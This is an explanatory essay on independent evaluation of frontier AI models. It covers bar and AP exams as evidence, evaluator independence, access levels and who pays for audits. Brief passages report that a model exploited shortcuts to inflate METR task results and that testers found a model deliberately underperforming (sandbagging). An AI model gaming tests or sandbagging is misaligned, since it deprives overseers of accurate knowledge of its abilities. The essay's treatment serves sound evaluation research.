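# Independent Evaluation of Frontier AI Models and the Use of Professional Exams as Evidence

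## Testing frontier models, and the exams used to do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer usually publishes claims about what it can do, and people deciding whether to buy or regulate the model want a way to check those claims. The best-known checks have used exams written for humans. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile, on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers that most US states use. People outside OpenAI ran that exam, and outside contractors graded essays from several other exams.

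### The steps of an evaluation

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an evaluation as a set of tasks given to a model, and a capability evaluation as one meant to measure what the model can do in a certain area. The paper is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, divides the work into three stages: choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, then analysing and reporting the results. The work can also be divided more finely into six steps, and a decision at any of them can change the score.

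The evaluator, meaning whoever designs, runs or grades the test, first decides which ability to measure and chooses questions that there is some reason to think measure it. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure. The questions must also be hard enough, because a test on which every strong model scores near the top no longer distinguishes between them. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, may raise the model's score above what it would get on questions absent from that data. The International Network advises evaluators to reduce this risk by keeping questions or answers private, which is impossible with an exam paper already on sale.

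One product name can cover several versions of a model, including snapshots from different points in training, with safety filters on or off and with more or less time to reason before answering. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute says it wants two versions of each model: the one the developer will release, and a "helpful only" one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Comparing them can reveal abilities that refusals hide. An outsider with only the public product cannot make that comparison, so access, meaning what evaluators can see and use, limits what they can find out.

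Prompting is the third step. The evaluator decides how to word the request, whether to include worked examples, which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets. Evaluators used to just type a question and judge the answer. Frontier models now work through long tasks with software tools, and the surrounding software (the "harness") can determine whether an ability shows up, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). In one set of UK hacking tests that OpenAI cites, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of the range. A score from such a test measures performance at the budget used, and the model's limit may be well above that score.

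Prompting can also inflate a score. If an evaluator keeps adjusting the prompt while checking results on the final questions, the prompt becomes fitted to those questions. The International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets: a handful for first experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% that the evaluator does not look at until the final run.

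A computer can easily grade multiple-choice questions by comparing letters. For essays and other open answers, human experts or, very often now, other language models need a rubric, which is a set of written instructions on what earns each mark. The AI Security Institute uses language models as graders and calibrates them against human experts' scores. It uses open questions despite the extra work because they give a much fuller picture of a model's abilities than multiple choice does.

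The evaluator then converts the marks into a figure, such as a percentage, an exam grade or a rank among human candidates, and publishes the result. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the claim under test, the exact system and budget, and the checks for distortions such as contamination. Those checks can change a result a great deal. METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI models by the length of task they can complete, counted in the hours a person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts instead of doing the work, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

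### Who does the testing

An outsider can do all six steps. Bommarito and Katz (2022) did so for GPT-3.5 in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, the predecessor of the GPT-4 bar test. They bought a practice paper, used the access that OpenAI sold to the public, and scored the answers themselves.

Sometimes outsiders do very little of the testing. In 2025 OpenAI tested how dangerous its downloadable model gpt-oss could become if somebody retrained it for harm. It ran the experiments itself and invited outsiders to review its methods and recommend changes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says this was because few organisations other than the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise to repeat such work. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, disclosed that it had made one material edit to its published review at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to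 an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper that the company considered confidential. In other cases OpenAI has asked outside specialists only for their judgement. For example, a panel of biology experts tried their own scenarios on GPT-5 and scored how much the model would help a novice.

All of this can be called external testing, so a reader needs to know which steps the outsiders performed and, separately, who controlled those steps. In the simplest arrangement, a developer tests its own model and publishes the scores in the model report, the document released with the model (also called a system card or technical report). The developer knows the model best and also decides which results others see.

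A developer may also hire an outside contractor to test its model. The contractor can be skilled and honest, but the developer sets the task and writes the contract. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. It also reviews and approves what they publish about the assessments.

Other evaluators are outside the developer's control, such as academics who buy ordinary access and publish what they like. Their difficulty is usually access. Government institutes are harder to classify, since no developer employs them but they need a developer's cooperation to test a model before release. *Third-party evaluation* usually means a test by any body that is neither the developer nor a customer relying on the result, so it includes hired contractors as well as evaluators the developer does not control. An evaluation is independent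 only if the evaluator is also free to choose methods, reach conclusions and publish them without undue influence from the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that this freedom is often missing. Outside evaluations typically happen because a company opts in or because it commissions and pays for them, and the paper argues that the company's side controls the terms in both cases.

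### The Uniform Bar Exam

Nearly every US state requires lawyers to pass a bar exam before they can practise. The typical candidate has spent at least seven years in higher education, three of them at law school, and then weeks or months preparing for the exam. Most states use the same version, the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE). The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a nonprofit, coordinates the UBE, which candidates first took in February 2011. In 2025, 46,885 people took it across 41 jurisdictions, according to NCBE's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*.

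The bar exam has three parts. The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) counts for 50% of the total and consists of about 200 multiple-choice questions, 25 of which are experimental and not scored. Most describe an invented dispute, including some details meant to distract, and offer four answers. In one public sample, a driver sues a railroad after a collision at a crossing. A neighbour who did not see the accident would testify that the train always sounds its whistle there, and the candidate has to decide whether a court may hear that testimony, and on what ground.

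The Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) counts for 30% and the Multistate Performance Test (MPT) for the remaining 20%. The MPT consists of two practical writing tasks that a beginning lawyer should be able to do, completed in a single three-hour session. Graders mark each task from 0 to 6, according to the Texas Board of Law Examiners' *Scoring and Weighting the Texas Bar Exam (UBE)*. NCBE scores the multiple-choice part centrally, but each state grades its own candidates' essays and practical tasks, so half of a UBE score depends on human graders' judgement. NCBE then puts the written marks on the same scale as the multiple-choice ones and reports a total out of 400.

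States set their own pass marks, which range from 260 to 270 in NCBE's current list. A candidate with 265 can qualify in Minnesota, where the mark is 260, but not in New York (266) or Texas (270).

NCBE is also replacing the exam with the NextGen UBE and will hold the last sitting of the old exam in February 2028. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 people in ten jurisdictions completed the new exam's first sitting in July 2026. The new exam is scored on a scale of 500 to 750, so a future model's NextGen score will not be directly comparable with GPT-4's 298.

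### Advanced Placement exams

The College Board runs the Advanced Placement (AP) programme, whose exams American high-school students take at the end of college-level courses in subjects from art history to physics. In 2025, 3.2 million students took 6.2 million AP exams (College Board, *Student Score Distributions*, 2025).

Most AP exams have a multiple-choice section, which a computer scores, and a free-response section of essays or worked problems. According to the College Board's *Score Setting and Scoring*, teachers and college faculty with experience in the subject gather each year to grade the free responses, after training on common guidelines. The College Board combines the two sections into a composite score, and four cutoffs divide the composite scale into grades from 1 to 5. A 5 means "extremely well qualified" and corresponds to an A in the matching college course, while a 3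 means "qualified" and corresponds to between a C and a B-minus.

AP exams are graded on a coarse five-point scale, and the top grade is much easier to reach in some subjects than in others. In College Board's *2026 AP Score Distributions* (2026), 15% of biology candidates received a 5, compared with 46% in Calculus BC, the more advanced of the two AP calculus exams.

No profession requires an AP score. According to College Board's *About AP Scores*, many colleges give credit for a 3 or better, or let the student skip the introductory course, but each college sets its own rules. A model that scores 5 in AP Biology has matched good students on the material of a first college course. News reports of AI "passing professional exams" have sometimes failed to distinguish AP exams from licensing exams, and OpenAI's table for GPT-4 listed AP subjects and the bar exam together under the heading of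 academic and professional exams.

### Scaled scores and percentiles

A scaled score is a raw score converted so that results from different sittings of an exam can be compared. Suppose a licensing board sets a 100-question exam twice a year, and the spring exam is harder. Ana answers 60 questions correctly in spring, and Ben answers 65 correctly in autumn. The board works out that a raw score of 60 in spring takes the same ability as a raw score of 65 in autumn, so it gives both of them a scaled score of 140.

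Now suppose that 200 people sat each paper, and that 150 scored below 140 in spring but only 100 did in autumn, when the candidates were stronger. A percentile is the percentage of a stated group of test-takers, called the comparison group, who scored lower, and it has no definite meaning without that group. Ana is therefore at the 75th percentile of the spring candidates and Ben at the 50th of the autumn candidates, although the board rates their performances as equal.

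The same is true of real bar exams. Bommarito and Katz estimate that a raw score of about 60% on the MBE may become a scaled score of about 133. Doubled to fit the 400-point scale, that is 266, New York's pass mark. NCBE's 2025 figures put a UBE score of 290 at about the 85th percentile in February but only the 51st in July. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Scores & Score Portability* warns candidates taking the new exam not to compare percentiles across sittings.

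### Why developers chose human exams

Familiarity must have been a large part of the appeal of professional exams. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects that AI researchers had used for years. Few people outside the field could have told whether that score was impressive, but most Americans have some idea of what it takes to pass the bar.

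The other advantage is that exams come with human scores. The International Network points out that without a baseline, such as human performance, an evaluator cannot tell whether 10% on a test is strong or poor. Producing a baseline from scratch is laborious. The AI Security Institute has to decide whom to test, how long to give them, whether to let them use the internet and how to make sure they try. Exam boards have already tested large numbers of people who had good reason to try, and they publish the results. They often publish past questions and marking guidelines too, so an evaluator can get most of a test ready-made. The practice material that Bommarito and Katz used cost about $300.

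Human scores make it easy to compare a model with people who took the same exam, but they do not establish what the comparison means. In the summary of its GPT-4 report, just before giving the bar exam result, OpenAI described the model as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". Readers of such a comparison, whether for GPT-4 or a later model, need to know whether the tester was free to report a result the developer would not have welcomed, and what a good exam score shows about the model.

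## What makes an evaluator independent of a developer

An evaluator's freedom over methods, conclusions and publication is a matter of degree, and the definition of independence rules out only "undue" influence from the developer because some influence is harmless. For example, a developer who reads a draft can improve the report by pointing out that the evaluator tested an outdated version of the model, but would make it worse by asking for a gentler conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, but no undue influence over the auditor's conclusions.

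On this definition, an evaluator can be independent of one developer but not another, and in one test but not the next. For example, a testing firm may depend on contracts from OpenAI but take no money from Google. The same firm may be free to publish anything about a model already on sale but need permission to write about an unreleased one.

People often use "independent" to mean external, competent, transparent or well resourced, but an evaluator can be any of these and still depend on the developer. A contractor hired by the developer is external, and the developer's own staff may be the most skilled testers available. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that evaluators disclose a test's purpose, method, model settings and limitations, along with any conflicts of interest. An evaluator could disclose all of this and also report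 that the developer chose the questions and approved the text. Readers would then know about the dependence, but disclosure would not reduce it. An evaluator with plenty of money and computers may also be dependent, since the developer may be supplying them.

### The conditions, and how each can fail

An evaluator should have no stake in the result. One who owns shares in the developer gains financially if the model looks good, and a bonus for a high score is an even more direct incentive. A company that sells software built on a model also has a stake, because a good result helps sell the software. For this reason, the role of Casetext, a legal-software company, in GPT-4's bar exam needs scrutiny. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in dangerous areas of biology, refuses any work where funding depends on its results.

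A flat fee removes any bonus for a good report, but the evaluator may still depend on the developer for future work. For example, a six-person testing firm that earns 80% of its income from one developer would have to dismiss most of its staff if that developer went elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors may believe future work depends on favourable findings even when their pay does not. They add that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

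An evaluator's independence depends as much on who controls the questions and methods as on who does the marking. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a complaint by Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Hiring an outside grader leaves the company in control of the test. If a developer privately tried its model on ten old exam papers and then hired an outsider to administer the one on which it did best, the score would overstate what the model can do, even if the outsider were scrupulous at every step.

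An evaluator also needs enough access and time to find problems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. It also reports that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones.

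An evaluator's independence depends partly on its access to the model. An evaluator given only a week and a chat window can be free to report whatever it finds, but the developer sets that time limit and can thereby make an unwelcome discovery unlikely without asking anyone to hide one. SecureBio partly addresses this by stating in its public reports when it thinks its access was insufficient.

A contract can restrict an evaluator's freedom to publish before the evaluator has found anything. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025, for example, require outside testers to get its written approval before publishing, and they class the testers' own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpted approval clause does not limit it to those grounds. Another, less restrictive excerpt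 lets researchers publish results from versions of the technology already on general release and ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets.

The approval clause therefore applies just before a model's release, when a damaging finding would be most useful. OpenAI may consent every time, but readers cannot check this because they would not know about a report that was never published.

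Finally, the evaluator must be able to keep working after an unwelcome finding. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on how people who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats. For example, a university group might publish an embarrassing result, apply the next year for the free computing credits it has always had, and be politely refused without a reason. The group could not prove retaliation, and other groups that heard the story might choose safer topics. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls for a common standard of protection for outside researchers who investigate flaws.

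### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators and developers have mostly settled these matters in private contracts negotiated one at a time. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, which develops standards for outside testing, published AEF-1, a common baseline written by Conrad Stosz and colleagues. It lists minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation.

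AEF-1 requires that an evaluator have enough technical access to assess the characteristic under test. According to Adan and colleagues, that means at least being able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally having access to its internals. If customers can retrain a model on their own data, the evaluator should be able to do so too. Charnock and colleagues add that AEF-1 recommends that the developer share relevant information, including the system prompt (the hidden instructions it gives the model), facts about training, its own test results and known weaknesses.

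Under the AEF-1 standard, an evaluator should have enough computing power and time to explore and to repeat tests after seeing the first results. The standard defines analytic autonomy as the evaluator's control over the scope of the assessment, the methods and how the results are presented. It also requires the evaluator to be open about its methods and to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and it forbids payment that depends on the result.

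AEF-1 covers most of the conditions above. Its strongest part is the clause on analytic autonomy, which would prevent a developer from picking the exam paper or editing the conclusion. It is weaker on income, because an evaluator with one large client has to disclose the dependence, which lets readers discount the report but doesn't make the evaluator more independent. AEF-1 also applies to one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator could meet every condition this year and lose its access next year because of what it wrote.

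Adan and colleagues object that organisations with ample infrastructure drafted most such standards and may have based them on their own circumstances. They compared eight African evaluations with AEF-1 and found that none documented all of its minimum conditions, though they concede that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

### Levels of access

"Sufficient access" is hard to enforce unless people can say how much access an evaluator had. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which combine access to the model, information about it, and time. Each level includes everything in the level before it. The levels build on a distinction between black-box testing, where the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and white-box testing, where the evaluator can examine and alter its internal workings. Grey-box testing falls in between.

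| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, training snapshots, versions without refusals or filters | Probabilities behind each word, retraining on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words | Full view of internal states and power to change them |
| Information | System prompt, topics in and out of the training data, brief statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of the developer's tests, tool and run-time settings | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
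| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, where a model has an ability but the test misses it. Suppose a model produces a certain short, dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 100 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read the probability the model assigns to that answer can find the 0.1% directly. Retraining the model on the evaluator's own data can also bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, similarly argues for access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, on the grounds that testing through the ordinary software interface cannot identify some systemic risks.

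Developers have reasons to limit access. Someone who analyses enough of the probabilities in the AL2 column can work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator with a version that never refuses could misuse it or have it stolen. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), whose project Google supported, sort the dangers into seven categories in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after it should have ended. They match each danger with safeguards but do not specify how much access is sufficient. Charnock and colleagues think developers can already provide AL2 with little security risk beyond what existing measures could handle. By contrast, when they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model.

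The access-level labels are not yet used consistently enough to quote alone. Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels as Charnock and colleagues, but they put the system prompt and the model's raw reasoning at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both at AL1. If a report states only "AL1 access", readers can't tell whether the evaluator could see the model's reasoning. Brundage and colleagues use a separate scale, AI Assurance Levels, to grade how much confidence an audit of a whole company deserves. The first level corresponds to the best current practice, and at the fourth an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They do not think levels three and four are feasible yet.

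AL1 is nearly always enough access to give a model an exam and collect its answers, but checking for contamination is harder. An outsider who wants to know whether a bar exam paper was in the training data needs to search that data or have someone else search it. Charnock and colleagues class controlled searches of the data among the most comprehensive kinds of disclosure. Without such a search, the evaluator has to take the developer's word about contamination, which can determine how useful the score is as evidence.

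### Control of the design and control of the infrastructure

AEF-1 and the access levels apply to an evaluator who is already in a position to run a test. Adan and colleagues look at how evaluators get into that position and who can remove them from it. Under their framework, PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence), an evaluator must be free of undue influence from the developer and from whoever supplies the computers, funding and model access. It must also be able to run and repeat its tests and to keep operating over time.

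The main idea in PAAI is to divide power over an evaluation into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, which tasks and measures to use, and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs. An organisation can have both, only one of the two, or neither, which gives four configurations. Adan and colleagues applied the scheme to twelve African evaluation projects dating from November 2022 to December 2025.

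| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the infrastructure | African cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, or both together | Outsiders | 4 |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Outsiders, or the project used none | 5 |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | 3 |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator runs the tests | 0 |

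One extractive case was a study of AI for reading fetal ultrasound scans. Hospitals in five African countries supplied images, and ten people from African institutions were named co-authors for collecting them, but a team in Barcelona designed the study and did the analysis. The work ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a shortage of hardware does not explain the division of labour. AfroBench, a test of language models in 64 African languages, is a case of dependent innovation because African researchers designed it but ran it on temporary credits from two technology providers.

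Only two projects received the highest rating for independence, and in both, the team controlled the design and the infrastructure. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, paid for computing with a foundation grant. The team behind SAfriSenti, a South African project, used university hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding. Teams that controlled only the design were rated partially independent at most.

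That result is less striking than it sounds because Adan and colleagues define independence to include the ability to run and repeat tests, which they acknowledge partly builds in the link with infrastructure. The framework also measures something broader than independence from a developer. One of the three cases of constrained independence, Lelapa AI, trained and benchmarked its own language model. PAAI can sensibly rate how much control Lelapa had over that work, but a buyer of the model would still want somebody else to test it.

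Government institutes are a more useful comparison here, because money explains less. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests that members of the International Network carried out between November 2024 and July 2025. In each test, the institutes that led it also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute began by annotating and analysing answers in Kiswahili. By the third test it was writing new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led that test, and the Kenyan tasks were scored with the lead institutes' tools. No published record shows Kenya running a model in any of the three tests. The same is true of Canada, a rich country, so poverty alone cannot explain the pattern.

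The arrangement mattered in the third exercise, where automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best able to notice bad scoring in Kiswahili had little control over the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the arrangement caused the errors, and public documents do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles or had no alternative.

Adan and colleagues treat infrastructure as the evaluator's own only if a provider cannot withdraw it at will. The developer of a closed frontier model can usually withdraw access to it, so even an outside evaluator who writes every question may still depend on the developer for access to the model.

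### What "significantly independent" can mean

Hardly any evaluator of a frontier model is completely independent, so people tend to use a phrase such as "significantly independent", which has at least two plausible meanings. It could mean that the evaluator has none of the ties on a list of disqualifiers, such as shares in the developer, pay that depends on the result, or a recent job there. It could also mean that the evaluator was free enough on every condition that an unfavourable report was a real possibility.

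The two readings often agree, and invented borderline cases show where they do not.

Priya is a law professor whose pension fund owns a tiny share of a developer. She buys ordinary access to its model, tests it on bar exam questions she wrote, and publishes the result on her own website. A strict list of independence criteria wrongly disqualifies her because of the pension. Her holding is worth a few dollars, the developer does not know she exists, and nothing would have stopped her from reporting a fail.

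Northgate, a testing company, owns no shares in the developer and is paid a flat fee, so it meets every criterion on the list. But the developer chose the exam, and the contract forbids publication without the developer's approval. Even if Northgate's staff are entirely honest, the public would probably never have heard about a bad score. The list is wrong again, this time because it counts an evaluator as independent when it isn't, which is more dangerous than the opposite error.

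Adding disqualifiers for contracts like Northgate's would improve the list. Outsiders can check a list, which is a great advantage, because it is harder to check whether an unfavorable report was a real possibility when none was written. But each item on a longer list would still be pass or fail, and the list would omit pressures that nobody thought of.

A third case is harder to judge on either reading. A government institute takes no money from the developer, designs its own tests and publishes without needing the developer's approval, but it sees models before release only because the developer agrees to show them. The institute meets every condition on the list. On the other reading, its independence depends on whether the developer would withdraw access after an unfavourable report, and on whether the staff think it would. The developer's past conduct is better evidence of this than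 a promise. If the institute published a damaging report last year and still received this year's model, an unfavourable report was evidently possible. If all its reports have been favourable, either the models were good or the institute was careful not to offend the developer, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

The definition based on real possibility is better, and the list is a quick way to catch obvious failures. The definition needs the phrase "on every condition" because strength on one condition cannot make up for failure on another. For example, an evaluator with generous funding, complete access and brilliant staff is of no use to the public if the developer can block its report.

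### How much a report is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much independence can matter. Suppose 200 models are up for testing and 100 of them are strong at legal work. A given model then has an even chance of being strong before any test.

Suppose two evaluators each assess 100 strong models and 100 that are not strong. The first is independent and fairly accurate. It reports "strong" for 90 of the strong models and 10 of the others, so a reader who sees such a report can be 90% confident in it. The second is less independent and gives developers the benefit of the doubt. It reports "strong" for 95 of the strong models and 50 of the others, so the reader should be only about 66% confident in such a report.

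In general, a report multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two percentages. For the independent evaluator the ratio is 90 to 10, or 9. For the dependent one it is 95 to 50, or 1.9. The dependent evaluator is slightly better at recognising strong models, but its praise is weak evidence because it also praises half of the weak ones. "A real possibility" of an unfavourable report may therefore be too low a standard, since the dependent evaluator meets it in the ordinary sense of the phrase. For an important decision, a reader would want the chance of a bad report on a weak model to be much higher than half.

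Criticism from the dependent evaluator, however, deserves about as much weight as criticism from the independent one. The dependent evaluator withholds a "strong" rating from only 5 of the 100 strong models and from 50 of the others, so after an unfavourable report the chance that the model is strong falls to about 9%. The same report from the independent evaluator would leave it at 10%.

Selective publication can do similar damage even when every tester is independent. Suppose a developer commissions three separate tests from evaluators as good as the independent one and publishes only the best result. If the model is strong, the chance of at least one positive result is 99.9%. If it is not, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A reader should therefore be about 79% confident that the model is strong, but one who doesn't know about the selection will be 90%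 confident. If the dependent evaluator runs the three tests, the justified confidence falls to about 53%, barely higher than with no report.

The unpublished results may matter more than the published one. If both unpublished tests were unfavourable, a reader who saw all three results should put the chance that the model is strong at 10%. The evaluator therefore has to be free to publish, because even honest testers cannot correct an impression they are not allowed to discuss.

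These sums assume that the three tests' errors are statistically independent, which is different from the tests being independent of the developer. Two professors who have never dealt with a developer may both use the same old bar exam. If that exam was in the model's training data, both scores could be too high for the same reason, and the second would add much less evidence than it seems to. An outside test counts as separate evidence only to the extent that its errors could have different causes from those of earlier tests.

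### Whether close cooperation makes better tests

One reasonable objection to emphasizing distance is that the evaluators who learn most about a model work closely with its developer. OpenAI has given outside testers early snapshots, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's written reasoning. It says the reasoning let testers identify cases where the model deliberately underperformed on a test (sandbagging), which might not have been visible in its answers. OpenAI also changed the procedure for its gpt-oss experiments in response to outside reviewers' comments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims and supplement its expertise.

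Cooperation with the developer can also make an evaluator's reports better evidence. Suppose a distant evaluator has such poor access that it reports "strong" for 80% of strong models and 30% of the others. If we start out 50% confident that a model is strong, a "strong" report raises our confidence to 73%. A cooperative evaluator with excellent access and a slight bias might report "strong" for 95% of strong models and 20% of the others. Its report would raise our confidence to 83%, making it better evidence despite the bias. Independence is worth having because it makes reports more accurate, but an independent evaluator with very little access may still be inaccurate.

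However, the cooperative evaluator can lose this advantage if closeness makes it more lenient. If it praises 40% of the weak models, its report is worth only 70%, and the distant evaluator's report is again worth more. Outsiders can usually find out how much access an evaluator had, but how lenient it has become is much harder to measure.

The objection also depends on the assumption that a developer must get some control in return for access. Brundage and colleagues propose secure test environments that would stop auditors from leaking a model's secrets and stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested one such system, though only on small models not in commercial use. More simply, a contract can already limit the developer's review of a draft to factual errors and trade secrets, set a deadline for that review, and leave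 the conclusions to the evaluator.

Professional exams require less cooperation from the developer. Bommarito and Katz needed no special access to give GPT-3.5 a bar exam, and an evaluator could do the same with any model sold to the public. Evaluators do need the developer's help to test a model before release or to find out whether the exam questions were in its training data. They can ask for both kinds of help and still choose the exam, grade it and publish the score without the developer's permission.

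## Who pays for evaluation, and what the rules require

Giving a model a published exam is cheap, but testing the model in depth can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Developers and philanthropic donors currently pay for most of this work. The AEF-1 standard requires that the evaluator's fee not depend on the result, but a developer can still reward a lenient evaluator by hiring it again.

### How repeat hiring rewards leniency

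Suppose 100 developers each have a weak model and hire an evaluator to test it. Fifty hire strict evaluators, who rate 10% of weak models as strong, and fifty hire lenient ones, who rate 50% as strong. All the evaluators charge the same flat fee, and no developer asks for anything improper. After a year, 5 developers with strict evaluators and 25 with lenient ones have favourable reports. These 30 are satisfied and rehire their evaluators. The other 70 each pick a new evaluator at random, so 35 go to strict evaluators and 35 to lenient ones. The strict evaluators now have 40 clients and the lenient ones have 60.

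The strict evaluators in this example have lost a fifth of their business even though nobody took a bribe or changed a report. Their managers can probably guess that strictness is the reason. The shift would be faster if developers asked each other about evaluators before hiring one. A developer with no legal duty to commission a test can also respond to a harsh report by hiring no evaluator.

Concern for its reputation gives an evaluator a reason to be strict, because developers gain little from the praise of a firm known to praise everything. But this protects the public only if people find out about bad reports in time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. As *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*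 recounts, agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

Financial auditing is a closer comparison, since auditors also inspect a company's confidential records and tell outsiders whether to believe its claims. Auditors, too, are paid by the company they assess. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the company while auditing it. According to the paper, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

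After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors. But companies still chose and paid their auditors, and Brundage and colleagues write that financial auditing again became "rubber stamping" before 2008.

The problem could be worse in AI. Financial auditors work to detailed accounting standards and break a written rule if they approve false accounts, but an AI evaluator who chooses easy tests may not break any. Large companies must also have their accounts audited, so they cannot avoid a strict auditor by skipping the audit.

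### Limits on evaluators whom the developer pays

If developers keep paying evaluators, rules can at least limit how much an evaluator could lose by being strict. Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for audits that promise more confidence. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to audits of a company's safety and security practices, but the same considerations apply to outside tests of any kind.

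| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can detect | What they could miss | Safeguards for independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Waiting periods between jobs at developers and auditors; a spread of clients; published contract terms |
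| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the auditors' monitoring tools | Money from a source other than the audited company |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

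At AAL-1, an auditor might report that a three-week test found no evidence that a model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might report that it repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

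An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely on trust, so a developer that reported only its best exam score would probably get away with it. An AAL-2 auditor should catch that. But the developer can pay the auditor at both levels. Only AAL-3 requires the money to come from elsewhere, and Brundage and colleagues did not consider AAL-3 feasible in January 2026. Waiting for AAL-3 before changing who pays seems unnecessary. AAL-3 is hard mainly because auditors would need complete access to models and continuous monitoring, but somebody other than the developer could pay for a three-week AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues call for progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026, but they recommend none in particular because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

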